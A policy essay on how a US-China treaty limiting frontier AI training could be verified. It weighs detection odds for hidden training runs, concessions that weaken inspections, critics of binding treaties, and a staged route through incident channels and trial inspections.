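Suppose the Chinese army puts 10,000 H100s in a new data center. China excludes the site, so nobody monitors it. American satellites detect the cooling equipment, and the United States asks what the building is for. China's national authority replies that the army uses it for logistics. The United States requests a challenge inspection, and China vetoes it. After about 290 days the army finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP and copies the model to ordinary data centers, where running an existing model is legal. American officials have suspected this for months but have no evidence to show their allies. China would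 likewise fear a hidden training run at a site in Nevada.

An invented example shows how the losses add up. Assume that monitors at a site have an 80 percent chance of noticing a forbidden run, a challenge inspection 50 percent, an outside audit of the country's records 30 percent and foreign intelligence 30 percent. If the checks work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 95 percent

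| Concession | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 95 percent |
| No monitors at the site | 76 percent |
| Veto over the inspection | 90 percent |
| Self-reporting instead of an outside audit | 93 percent |
| All three | 30 percent |

Together, the three concessions cause a loss of 65 percentage points, compared with about 20, 5 and 2 separately, because each removes a check that would have made up for the loss of another. Senators who voted on them separately could approve all three without seeing the combined loss.

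A drafter can guard against it by requiring, for every site, at least one source of evidence that the host government does not control and at least one consequence that it cannot veto. In the rewrite, the evidence comes from observing devices at commercial sites and from power meters and a chip count at military sites. Foreign observers join the search at hidden sites.

The rewrite has a weakness at hidden sites, because a government that controls its judges could have them refuse every warrant. The trade penalty should therefore begin 30 days after a refusal for any reason, unless the host supplies other convincing evidence. This rule might hurt American companies when an American judge protects someone's rights, but without it a Chinese court order could end any investigation.

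### What the purpose requires

The agreement could limit training without many of the provisions that offend American critics: a foreign signature on permits, a Director-General who makes rules, a remote off switch, auditors inside companies and a right to bomb. It would still need a chip register that outsiders can check, some way to tell training from ordinary use at large sites, a cap on exempt chips and access to suspected hidden sites. Less ambitious agreements would need much less than this.

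| Aim | What other countries must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Receive a prompt warning |
| Share test results | Read the results and perhaps repeat some of the tests |
| Announce large training runs | Compare the notices with satellite images and other intelligence |
| Cap training for several years | Check the register and exempt stocks, monitor large clusters, visit suspected sites |
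| Prevent superintelligence for decades | Do all this for ever smaller clusters and verify limits on research |

The more a country stands to lose if the other side lies, the more intrusive verification needs to be. A government that never hears about a Chinese incident is no worse off than without the agreement, but one that stops its own training while China continues may be much worse off. Under the draft's Article XIII, the technical body runs the tests and keeps the details secret by default. A modest agreement could instead let each country test its own models and exchange summaries, with no foreign access to the models.

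Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged before the September summit that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers might be possible. The incident channel announced days later fits that forecast. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Neither measure requires an inspector or a permit. The channel does need people to answer alerts, but public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

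The list for preventing superintelligence may already be too short, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues think this would also apply to a model that can automate much of AI research, and Dario Amodei's warnings in September 2026 suggest that such a model is close. If so, even the original draft, which is already intrusive, would need closer checks on existing models.

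### Too much treaty or too little

Some critics would reject the rewrite because it is a binding treaty. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that governments cheat when their security is at stake, that monitoring would need deep access to models, data and code, which rivals are unlikely to grant, and that countries cannot agree on what "safe" AI means. They also fear that a treaty would harm free speech and the American lead in AI. They welcome dialogue but think it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

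Their point about defining safety applies to broad conventions on AI and human rights, but a FLOP limit does not depend on shared values. Their claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" also goes too far. The Soviet Union complied with the INF Treaty by destroying the missiles it banned and admitting American inspectors, although the United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

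Their comparison with nuclear weapons is harder to judge. McBride and Thierer think nuclear treaties are easier to monitor, partly because the necessary components are often scarce and hard to move. Belfield points out that AI hardware is scarcer in one respect. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain are carried out by only one to three companies. But McBride and Thierer expect advanced training to become cheaper, and the shrinking cluster sizes above support that expectation. Hardware controls will work for only a limited time unless something also slows research.

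Other critics would say the rewrite concedes too much. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations could reassure anyone, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think an agreement without them would fail. They would object that the rewrite lets companies train larger models, leaves small clusters alone and allows the methods to improve. That criticism is correct if the aim is a halt lasting decades.

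Still, stricter terms do not always make an agreement safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, argues that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, so they will probably want a plausible way to leave. Under the original draft, leaving has serious consequences, and a country that has left can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence. A government that expected to change its mind might prefer to cheat in secret. If either country would abandon a strict agreement, a milder one that both keep could delay dangerous systems longer.

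Both kinds of critic also worry about countries that never join. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter an AI project outside it. This is persuasive while outsiders depend on the coalition's hardware, but less so as the clusters needed for such a project shrink.

### Introducing the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their agreement, which they present as hypothetical rather than as a recommendation. At first, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems, and both countries would start tracking chips. Next, the countries would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly descriptions of their most consequential AI systems, excluding weights and algorithms,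 and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test verification methods together only after these steps, and the full agreement would come last.

The two governments have taken a few of these steps. The incident channel and the dialogue fit the second stage. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The understanding on military AI that Udinmwen describes resembles the promises of the first stage. The governments have not announced a promise on cyberattacks, a shared count of chips or advance notice of training runs.

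This route lets the United States learn how China behaves before giving up anything valuable, an advantage for people who distrust any treaty. It also keeps strong terms as the goal for those who fear weak ones. But good behavior in the early stages proves little, because a government that reports incidents honestly, at almost no loss to itself, could still cheat on a training limit, where it has far more at stake.

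Trial inspections would be a better test. American and Chinese teams could each try the full procedure at one commercial data center in the other country before either government accepted a limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests using the enforcement of American export rules to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. It rates site visits as invasive, video inspections as fairly invasive but only during setup, and timing checks on a chip's location as not invasive. Within the United States, Belfield proposes that companies first notify the government of the largest training runs, then assess their risks and perhaps eventually seek approval. The country would then have a working regulator before the Senate considered a treaty.

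If negotiators chose a limit now but started it later, better algorithms would loosen it in the meantime. Scher and colleagues add that more chips will have spread by then and that governments may have built secret sites. Negotiators should therefore set the limit's level when it takes effect rather than when talks open.

The early stages could also end up replacing the later ones, since a president can run a hotline and a dialogue without Senate approval. Congress could prevent that by setting a deadline. Two years after the first exchange of information, for example, the president would have to submit an agreement with limits and inspections or explain publicly why the United States should not have one.
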